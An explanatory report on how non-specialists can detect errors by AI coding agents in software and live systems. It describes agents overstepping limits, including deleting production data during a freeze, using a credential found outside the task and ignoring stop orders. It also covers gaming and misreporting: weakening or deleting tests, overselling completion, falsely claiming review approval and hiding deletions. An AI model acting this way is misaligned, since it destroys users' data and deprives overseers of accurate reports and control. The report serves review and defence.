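# How non-specialists can catch the errors of AI agents in software and live systems

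## What do AI agents do, and who are the non-specialists who review them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer), a browser or a cloud account. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on it, whereas an agent takes the action itself. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, describes the change as a move from consulting an AI to delegating work to it. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because chatbots use tools too. In one week of June 2026, 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, involved an outside tool, compared with 60.3% of exchanges with Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work.

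Agents became everyday tools in software first, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on agents that employees run without their company's approval, describes the same tools spreading to analysts, marketers and managers. In software, agents write programs, change servers and release products, and a person still has to decide whether to accept the result. That person is now often a non-specialist reviewer, someone who must accept or reject an agent's work without the training to judge it by reading the code or configuration. OpenAI said in late September 2026 that Codex and ChatGPT Work had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The 35 million includes people who use the two products for office work, so it is an upper bound on the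 number who use them to make software.

### One request, from instruction to live site

Suppose the owner of a small online shop types "add a refund button to my shop's site". The agent first opens the site's files and looks for the page that lists a customer's orders and the code that handles payments. Then it drafts a plan to put a button on the order page, send the refund through the payment company, mark the order as refunded, and write some tests.

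Some tools wait for the owner to approve or amend the plan, and others proceed without waiting. The plan is in ordinary language, so the owner can check it against the shop's rules on refunding postage or orders older than thirty days. If neither the request nor the plan covers these points, the agent will guess. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on coding agents neglects the people using them. It describes the resulting cycle, in which the agent builds on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and adds a requirement, and the next version contains a new misunderstanding.

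Next the agent edits the code. The reviewer can then look at the changed files, which most tools display as a "diff", a list of the lines the agent removed and added. Programmers do much of their reviewing at this point. The shop owner can see that a payments file changed, and perhaps that a file with no obvious connection to refunds changed too, but can't tell whether the new lines are right.

The agent makes most of the decisions about how to carry out a task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average,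 and sometimes more than a hundred. So an owner who approves a four-line plan has approved the aim but very few of the decisions about how to achieve it. Users are also handing over larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

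The agent then runs tests, which are small programs that each run part of the software and compare the outcome with an expected one. The reviewer gets a result such as "12 passed". How reliable this result is depends on who wrote the tests, though it looks like the most objective item in the process. Wang and colleagues point out that if the same AI wrote both the tests and the code, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and somebody has to check whether they capture what the user wanted. If the agent assumed that every refund covers the full price, it probably also wrote a test that expects the full price, and that test will pass.

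Somewhere along the way the agent may stop and show an approval prompt, a request for permission before it takes an action such as installing a software package, changing the customer database or publishing the new version. Which actions trigger a prompt depends on the tool and its settings. The owner typically sees a command and a choice between allowing and refusing it. To make sense of that choice the owner needs four terms:

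- Production is the live system that customers use.
- Staging is a copy of that system kept for trying out changes.
- A backup is a saved copy of files or data from which someone can restore them after a loss.
- An access credential is a password or digital key that lets a person or a program into a system, such as the shop's account with the payment company.

Deploying software means putting it on the system where it will run. If the agent deploys a faulty refund button to staging, and staging has only a dummy payment account, no money moves. If it deploys the button to production, customers get it immediately. What the agent can damage depends on its credentials, even if the request is worded modestly.

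Finally, the agent writes a summary. It might report in a short paragraph that the button is in place, the tests pass and the site is live. The log is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons (research papers often call it a trace). It is far longer than the summary and mostly technical. In Anthropic's data, the agent produced about 2,400 words of output for each instruction, and a typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work. The owner can also try the running product by opening the site, buying something and pressing the button, without reading any code.

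### Visible failures and silent defects

A visible failure is an error that has an obvious sign, such as a crash or a failed test. For example, the owner presses the refund button and gets an error page. A silent defect is an error that goes unnoticed because the product still runs and passes the supplied checks. The refund button works, but a customer who presses it twice gets the money twice, or a customer who changes the order number in the page's address can refund somebody else's order.

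Whether an error is "silent" here depends on which checks someone has run. An owner who presses the button twice on staging will see the double refund without knowing how to program, but has to think of trying it. The problem with the order number in the address is harder to think of, because most shop owners don't know that people try changing it.

Visible failures are also the easiest for agents to fix, because an agent can read an error message and act on it. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. Some of that drop may reflect people bringing other kinds of work to the agent. Even if better code caused all of it, the drop would be evidence only about errors that people noticed and asked the agent to fix, not about silent defects.

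### Three kinds of non-specialist

The shop owner is one of the people who build an app without programming, the group with the least information for judging an agent's work. They usually rely on vibe coding, which means making software by instructing an AI in ordinary language, with little or no reading of the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term in a post of 2 February 2025. He described accepting every change the AI proposed, no longer reading the diffs, and pasting error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the errors. This procedure depends almost entirely on visible failures, because the user has nothing to paste when there is no error message.

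Karpathy can program, and so could the people in the first close study of vibe coding. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed five videos, totalling more than eight hours, of people building software this way while thinking aloud. They concluded that vibe coding still requires programming expertise but changes where it is applied. The people in the videos scanned generated code quickly, managed what information the AI had, and judged when to edit by hand. The study therefore gives a fair idea of the skills an untrained app builder lacks, but because it included no such people, it is a poor guide to how they get on.

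Many non-specialists accept software they cannot read. Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at Lovable, a service that turns a written description into a working web app, reports in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that its users create 1.2 million new projects every week. *Lovable* (Stan, 2026) reports the company's own finding that 80% of its builders are non-technical. The company has an interest in reporting large figures, and a "project" can be anything from an abandoned experiment to a shop that takes money. Even if the true figures are much lower, the number of non-specialists accepting such software is large.

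The app builder can judge whether the product does what they had in mind, including the look of the page, the wording, and the rules of their own business. They are the best available authority on those rules, such as whether the shop refunds postage. They cannot tell whether the code in a diff is sound, whether twelve passing tests cover anything important, or whether a command in an approval prompt is routine or destructive. They may not think to ask who else can get at the data, or what happens when two customers order the last item at the same moment.

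An expert in another field has a strong prior idea of what the right answer looks like, which the app builder may lack. Suppose a biologist asks an agent for a script that merges two spreadsheets of gene measurements and plots the result. She may not be able to read the script, but she knows roughly how a well-studied gene should behave, and if it behaves differently in the plot she will look for the reason. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, but who tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules the script must enforce and catches the unusual case it mishandles at the end of the month. By June 2026, knowledge workers other than developers made up about 20% of the more than 5 million weekly users of Codex, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is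 becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

Anthropic's findings suggest that knowledge of the subject can make up for much of the disadvantage of not knowing code. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached what the company calls verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everybody else. Expertise in the task made more difference. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at an intermediate level or above. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), a laboratory study, gives more weight to training in computing.

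Anthropic's numbers have two limitations here. An AI model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent, so people who caught mistakes were more likely to count as experts. And "verified" meant that the transcript contained some hard sign of success, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's own confirmation, all of which can be present when the work has a defect nobody has noticed. The figures are decent evidence that people outside software can get an agent to finish a job, but much weaker evidence that they can tell when the result is wrong.

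The biologist is likely to miss errors that leave a plausible result. If the script drops every sample whose label has a stray capital letter, the plot may still look reasonable with a tenth of the data missing. She is also no more able than the shop owner to tell whether the script has left an access credential where others can find it.

Junior developers, and experienced developers working outside their own area, are less obviously non-specialists, because they can read code. They can go through a diff, run the tests and notice that the agent has changed a file it shouldn't have. But they may not know how this particular kind of system goes wrong. A phone game developer who reviews the refund button can understand every line and still not know that a payment company may send the same confirmation twice, and that the code has to ignore the repeat.

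The juniors seem to be aware of the gap. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students on a course in which they built software with agents; most had already worked in software development, mainly as interns. While 61% believed they could instruct an agent to produce the result they wanted, only 36% believed they could assess whether its code was correct. More than half did not believe they could debug an error without help, and about as many doubted they could write tests. These figures are beliefs about ability in one small class, not detection rates (the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer recognises as faulty).

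Experienced developers also supervise agents differently depending on how familiar the work is. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 people with at least three years of professional experience work with agents on tasks they chose. The nine doing familiar work all carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Of the four doing unfamiliar work, one did most of the coding himself. The other three set the requirements and let the agent lead the work, without necessarily reviewing its code.

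Those three sceptically monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour as it ran. Two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install, and the third tracked down misbehaving code with a debugger, a tool for pausing a running program and inspecting it. Three people are too few to generalise from, but the pattern fits Wang and colleagues' reading of earlier research, in which experienced programmers tend to inspect the details of the code while novices rely on plain-language explanations and visible results. Outside their own area, some professionals evidently review more as novices do, though with better instincts about what to refuse.

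## What errors do agents leave in the software they hand over?

A reviewer who judges an agent's work by using the product, as the shop owner must, will see some errors on the screen at once. Others appear only with particular inputs, such as when a customer pays with a voucher. Still others don't change how the product behaves in ordinary use, so a reviewer could find them only in the code, the tests or the agent's log.

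Programmers miss errors too. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% had at some point accepted AI-written code that later proved to have a subtle bug. The figure covers no fixed period, so it shows that the experience is normal but not how often it happens. Frequency is hard to measure because counts tend to include only the errors that somebody noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and identified errors by the moments when a developer corrected, rejected or overrode the agent. This method cannot find defects that developers accepted without noticing.

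### Missed requirements and edge cases

If the owner asked for customers to be emailed after each refund and the agent left this out, one trial refund will reveal the omission. Errors in edge cases, which are unusual but legitimate situations, are harder to spot. Suppose a customer buys a €50 jacket with a €10 voucher, and the agent's code refunds the listed price. The customer paid €40 and gets €50 back. Refunds on all other orders are correct, so the owner will see the error only by refunding a trial order that used a voucher.

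The agent's own tests will probably miss the voucher too. Tests written by somebody else are better evidence, but they can also miss problems. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet real tasks from software projects. The agent's work passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none that a project could accept as it stood.

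The result shows that software can pass even an independent test suite and still be work that an expert would send back. It does not mean that 15 products were broken, because maintainers may also refuse a change for reasons that wouldn't matter to a shop owner, such as missing documentation. The model dates from early 2025, so neither figure is a fair estimate for current agents.

### Fallbacks and invented data

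A fallback is code that takes over when something fails. Good programs use fallbacks, such as showing a grey box when a product photo doesn't load. But a fallback hides an error when it produces something that looks like a real result. Suppose the shop's sales page uses an outside service to convert foreign orders into euros, and the agent's code sets the exchange rate to 1 whenever the service doesn't respond. During an outage, an order for 6,000 yen goes into the accounts as €6,000. The page still loads normally, and its figures are correct on every other day.

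Invented data can enter a product in a similar way. An agent that can't connect a page to the shop's sales records may fill it with sample figures to show the layout, and then leave them there. Only somebody who knows roughly what the shop sold last month will recognise them as false. Training may encourage both habits, because developers partly reward agents for successful outcomes, and a plausible default might pass a test that a crash would fail.

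*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example from outside software. The consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report containing invented academic references, which an academic outside the firm identified after publication. The paper collects 695 incidents, and this is one of 152 in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later work or other people. The incidents come from public databases, which can only include failures that somebody eventually found, so these figures do not show how often errors go undetected.

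### Access rules that admit the wrong people

An access rule determines who may read or change which data. When the rule is too loose, the owner usually notices nothing wrong, because the rule should let the owner in anyway. The error appears only when someone who should be refused makes a request.

An app built with Lovable, an AI app builder, can look correct while exposing customers' records to other visitors. Such an app runs largely in the visitor's browser, which often requests data directly from Supabase, an outside database service. Rules in the database, known as row-level security, are supposed to stop one visitor from reading another's records. If those rules are missing, a customer's page still displays only that customer's orders, because the page requests only those. But a visitor who edits the request to cover all orders will receive every customer's orders.

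*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Palmer found this weakness on 20 March 2025 while looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. Changing one query returned the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to find out how common the problem was. It opened the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's own showcase, found the requests each page sent to outside services, and altered them to ask for everything. The script found inadequate rules in 170 projects, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers and payment details. The script may have missed leaks because it checked only homepages and never logged in. The showcase also isn't a random sample of apps.

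The two reported the problem to Lovable on 21 March. In April the company added a security scan, but by Palmer's account the scan checked only whether an app had any access rule, not whether the rule was right. In late May Palmer went back to Linkable, where the rules now appeared to work for logged-in users. When Palmer deleted the part of the request that identified the user, the data was accessible again, and Palmer could also add a record marked as paid without paying.

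Lovable disputes that it is at fault. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical and records the company's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. In a public reply quoted by Semafor, Lovable also admitted that its security was not yet at the level it wanted. Palmer's employer, a rival of Lovable, stood to gain from the company's embarrassment, but an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same weakness and demonstrated it in public.

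An agent can also write an access rule backwards. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an education app that Lovable had featured on its site, and found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. The worst was a check that let in visitors who had not logged in and blocked those who had. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports that anyone could delete accounts, change credit balances and send bulk emails without logging in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, 4,538 of them student accounts, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

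An inverted access check should be easier to notice than a missing one, because it blocks legitimate users. It is unclear why this one went unnoticed, but it may have protected functions that ordinary users rarely needed.

Khan found the inverted check in one app. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that it shipped in more than 170 apps. They seem to have combined Khan's discovery with Palmer's scan, which found missing or inadequate rules almost a year earlier. The distinction matters to a reviewer because a missing rule lets strangers in without inconveniencing legitimate users.

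A wrong setting can also leak data, even when the code is sound. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, a security company, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit and two similar tools. Many were presumably meant to be public, but about 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made an app public unless its owner changed the setting, and search engines had indexed many of the apps.

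### Exposed passwords and unsafe components

An app that displays a map needs a key to the map company's service, and the quickest way to make the map appear is to write the key into the page's code. The map then works, but anyone who opens the page's source in a browser can copy the key and, unless the owner has restricted its use, run up charges on the owner's account. A secret key is safer on a server that makes the requests for the page, but setting this up takes more work and the map looks the same to the user.

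Palmer's scan found accessible keys for Google Maps, eBay and Google's Gemini AI service. But a visible key is not always a fault. Palmer first thought a Supabase key visible on Linkable was the leak, then realised that Supabase makes this key public by design and that the fault was the missing rules. A non-specialist who finds a key in the code is unlikely to know whether it is meant to be public.

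Agents can also leave unsafe components in software, and these are hard to notice. Most software includes packages, which are ready-made code from other people, and agents install them as they work. An agent that learned about a package from old examples may install a version with a known security hole, or it may choose a package that nobody maintains any more. The product behaves the same with a safe or an unsafe version until somebody exploits the hole. A file in the project lists the packages and their versions, but someone has to compare that list with published warnings.

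Any overall rate of insecure code depends on the tool, the task and what counts as a flaw. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) cites an experiment by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of 1,689 programs generated by GitHub Copilot contained vulnerabilities. That experiment tested an early code-completion tool, so its result is mostly of historical interest. Palmer's 10.3% is a share of finished apps, which are closer to what a non-specialist receives, but it covers only one type of flaw on one platform in March 2025.

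Fawzy and colleagues also reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources on vibe coding. Many of the people in these sources skipped testing, used the output unchanged or left the checking to the AI, so a flaw of this sort could easily reach the public.

### Tests that an agent weakens or writes to pass

Suppose a test checks that refunding a €30 order returns €30, and the agent can't get the payment code to work. It can delete the test, loosen it so that any amount passes, or write code that returns 30 for that one order. In each case the test report shows no failures, but the refund button may still fail for real customers. The owner can see the change only in the code, unless the agent deleted the test and the owner remembers that there used to be twelve tests instead of eleven.

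Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tampering with tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

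The table gives rates for eight of the 20 models tested. Those for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
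| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Agents can cheat much more often in other conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Agents also copied each other, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat. The experiments and Gray Swan's tracker used different tasks, so the gap between 33% and 0.8% doesn't measure the effect of the instruction. Still, an owner who tells an agent only to "make the tests pass" creates conditions close to those in Vaid's experiments.

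Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable check. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### False reports of completion

An agent's closing summary can be wrong even if the agent has not changed the tests. It may list "refund emails: done" when the code contains only an empty placeholder for sending them. The owner can discover this error by making a refund and waiting for the email. The owner can verify a claim such as "I checked the payment code for security problems" only in the agent's log, because the check leaves no trace in the product.

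Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, measured such claims in real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, the agent was asked to update a set of tests. It removed a failing test and noted the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests.

Zhang used an AI model to judge each session against a written rubric for "overselling", which covers false, misleading or overconfident claims of success. The model flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. "Severe" meant that the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, so these figures exclude milder exaggeration. At 1.8%, a user would expect about one severe case in 50 sessions. The difference between the two collections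 suggests that this rate doesn't apply to everyone, and neither collection shows how often agents mislead people who can't read code.

The same study looked for sessions in which the agent weakened the review of its work without permission, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it. Severe cases made up 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's own.

### Changes nobody asked for

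An agent asked to add a refund button may also tidy up the postage calculation or replace a software package that the payment page uses. Agents have to work out what a request leaves unsaid, and they sometimes go beyond what the user would consider part of the job. The extra change appears in the list of changed files, but in the product it shows only if somebody uses the altered feature. An owner who is testing refunds has no particular reason to check postage.

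Users often complain that agents make unwanted changes. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them "overeagerness" and only 1.2% "test tampering". Nobody has verified the reports, and the numbers depend on what people notice and choose to post about. An unwanted change to a page is easier to notice than a loosened test, so the two percentages are poor evidence of which error is more common. The classifier rated the effects as negligible or minor in about 79% of all the reports. The serious cases include deletions in live systems, where the agent's actions do damage directly.

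### Which errors have newer models reduced?

The clearest improvement is that newer models tend to cheat less. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have low cheating rates on Gray Swan's tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the two aren't fully comparable because Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models. Not all new models have low rates, however; Gemini 4 Hydrogen's was 18.6%. The choice of model therefore matters, but people who use an app-building service may not know which model it runs.

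Agents have probably also become better at avoiding or repairing visible failures, which would fit the fall in debugging sessions that Anthropic reported. There is less evidence of progress on silent defects. METR's review covers one model and Palmer's scan covers a single month, so neither can show a trend. Zhang warns against using the overselling figures to compare models because each model worked on different sessions.

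Semafor pointed out in 2025 that vibe-coded software could have major security flaws even if the model wrote flawless code. For example, a service that makes every app public by default will expose private data no matter how good its model is.

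## What goes wrong when agents act on live systems?

Defective code does no harm until someone runs it, so a reviewer has some time to find the defect. An agent working on a live system can do harm immediately. If it deletes the customer database while adding the refund button, the button may work perfectly, but rejecting the agent's work won't restore the customers' records.

### Errors of action and the conditions that make them worse

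The agent itself can make four kinds of error:

- It acts in the wrong environment. The owner asks it to clear out the trial orders on staging, and it clears out the real orders in production. The two systems are near-copies, so the agent may have only an address or an identification number to tell them apart.
- It uses a destructive command as a repair. The database rejects a change because some old orders don't fit a new format, so the agent deletes the table of orders and creates an empty one. The error message disappears, and so do the orders.
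- It opens private data to the public. Product photos don't load because their folder is private, so the agent makes the whole folder public, including the invoices in it.
- It ignores an instruction to stop. The owner tells it to change nothing until Monday, and it carries on.

How much damage an agent's error causes depends largely on how people have set up the system. A credential may allow more than it should, such as when a key meant for reading sales figures can also delete data. Backups may be stored in the same place as the data they protect, so one command can delete both.

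Destructive repairs are tempting because they often work. Programmers routinely delete a staging system and rebuild it from instructions in the code, but code can't restore customers' orders deleted from a live system.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects failed repairs to cause worse outages as companies let agents fix live systems on their own. To do this, agents need permission to act without asking. He predicts that when a fault is too complex for them, they will try fixes that make it worse. The people who step in will then have to untangle the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making more. He gives no example of an outage that has gone this way.

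The exposed apps that Red Access found show what it looks like when data is open to the public, whatever the cause. None of the four cases below involved this kind of exposure.

### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's app-building agent. The project was under a "code and action freeze", an order to make no changes to the live system, but the agent ran commands that deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) reconstructs the events from Lemkin's social media posts.

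When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had acted without permission and panicked when its database queries returned no results. It also told him that a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself.

The agent made at least three errors. It ignored the freeze, deleted data and gave wrong advice about recovery. Its talk of panic is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain its actions produces an explanation that sounds plausible whether or not it is accurate.

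Replit's design made the deletion possible. Amjad Masad, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this should never be possible. The agent was working on a draft but could reach the live data. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development and production databases and improve its rollback system. He also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat, which suggests that the freeze had been an instruction to the agent that the software did not enforce.

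Masad's reply confirms the deletion and the missing separation. The agent's bad advice and the scale of the loss rest on Lemkin's account.

### Kiro: a thirteen-hour outage and two explanations

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. In mid-December 2025, its Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*.

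The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, traced the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Standard's account of that report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Wang and colleagues, in their study of 695 incidents, add that Kiro had been assigned to fix a bug. If so, the repair was destructive. It took a working service away from customers, although rebuilding from scratch can be a reasonable way to fix a system that nobody is using.

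Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation. It blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. In the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the company says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

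These explanations are compatible, because the Financial Times describes what the agent chose to do and Amazon describes why it was able to do it. Amazon's statement does not mention the deletion. The company sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the permissions, but they do seem to have been at fault. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's sources said that the agent's work had not needed the approval that a human engineer's would. Amazon has since made review by a colleague mandatory for access to production.

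The size of the incident is also in dispute. Amazon says it was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Three employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had contributed to an earlier outage, but Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. Neither side reports any data loss, so the case provides no evidence about backups.

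### PocketOS: nine seconds and a missing backup

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the following sequence:

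1. The agent was doing a routine task on staging when it came across a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage similar to a disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for a credential that would let it do this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that credential for adding and removing web addresses.
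4. It sent Railway a single request. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume, which held the live database.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. The latest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it, then spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

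The agent confused two environments, tried to fix a problem by deleting something, and took a credential that nobody had given it for the task. When asked why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as a confession, because a model can write an apology without understanding what it did.

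Crane says that the agent broke explicit safety rules. The rule it quoted back to him banned destructive "git" commands, which can erase a program's saved history, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording may not have covered the deletion, though it plainly went against the rule's purpose. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", so the systems an agent connects to must enforce them.

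Crane writes that every Railway credential has full powers. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could restrict a credential to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating credentials didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS had ended up with the most powerful type.

Both may be partly right. Those restrictions limit where a credential works. A credential for managing the live site's web addresses has to work in production, so it might have allowed the deletion even under the tightest restriction. To limit which actions were possible, Railway offered a separate sign-in method designed for outside apps.

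Railway also gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but only if they had deleted it on its website. When a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab writes that the company has now extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

More of the backups survived than Crane first thought. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's website showed none available after the deletion. But the company also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, and it used them to restore the database. Tom's Hardware later reported that the data had been restored, "apparently in full". Early headlines about a permanent loss are therefore out of date, though PocketOS and its customers still had more than a day of disruption.

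Other Railway customers may not get the help that PocketOS got. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a small business asked for the same help after somebody had deleted data inside its database. It was told that its situation was very different, because in the PocketOS case the whole volume had been deleted through Railway's own system.

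Railway confirms the request, the credential's excessive permissions and the recovery. This report relies on Crane's account for what the agent was working on beforehand, what rules it had and what it wrote afterwards.

### A lost television season and a disputed cause

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, about a month before its premiere. According to Örn's summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and the deleted project could not be recovered. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing of any AI involvement.

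TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently. She blamed human error and a backup that hadn't worked, but added that most production companies use AI. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that AI could still have played some part, for instance as a tool somebody was using. By 19 October, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, TV4's investigation had found human error "with no AI involved".

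This is not an established agent error. Only Aftonbladet's sources say an agent did it, and only TV4 says none did. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out that even the sources' account leaves out what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server, so we can't judge whether it misunderstood its task or carried out a bad instruction.

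Whether a person or an agent deleted the edit, they had permission to delete the only usable copy, which was an undisputed fault in the backup. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027.

### What could a non-specialist have noticed, and when?

The best opportunities to catch the errors came before the agent started. A non-specialist can't easily tell what a credential allows, and even Crane, who runs a software company, was wrong about his. But anyone can look up the date of the last backup and ask where it is stored. At PocketOS, the latest copy outside the volume was three months old, and everything newer was on the volume itself. A television producer could have asked a colleague to open one finished episode from the backup.

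To find out whether his draft app shared a database with the live one, Lemkin could have added a made-up company to the draft and looked for it in the live version. At Amazon, a manager who didn't know the code could have asked whether the agent's changes needed the same second approval as an engineer's.

People had much less to notice while the agents were acting. Nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion, especially without knowing that it has begun. Someone watching Replit's agent might have realised that any activity during a freeze was wrong. If Kiro displayed a request to delete the environment, even an untrained person could have recognised the word "delete" as a warning, but it is unclear whether the engineer saw such a request.

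Telling an agent to stop may not be enough, even when somebody is watching. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent to planning.

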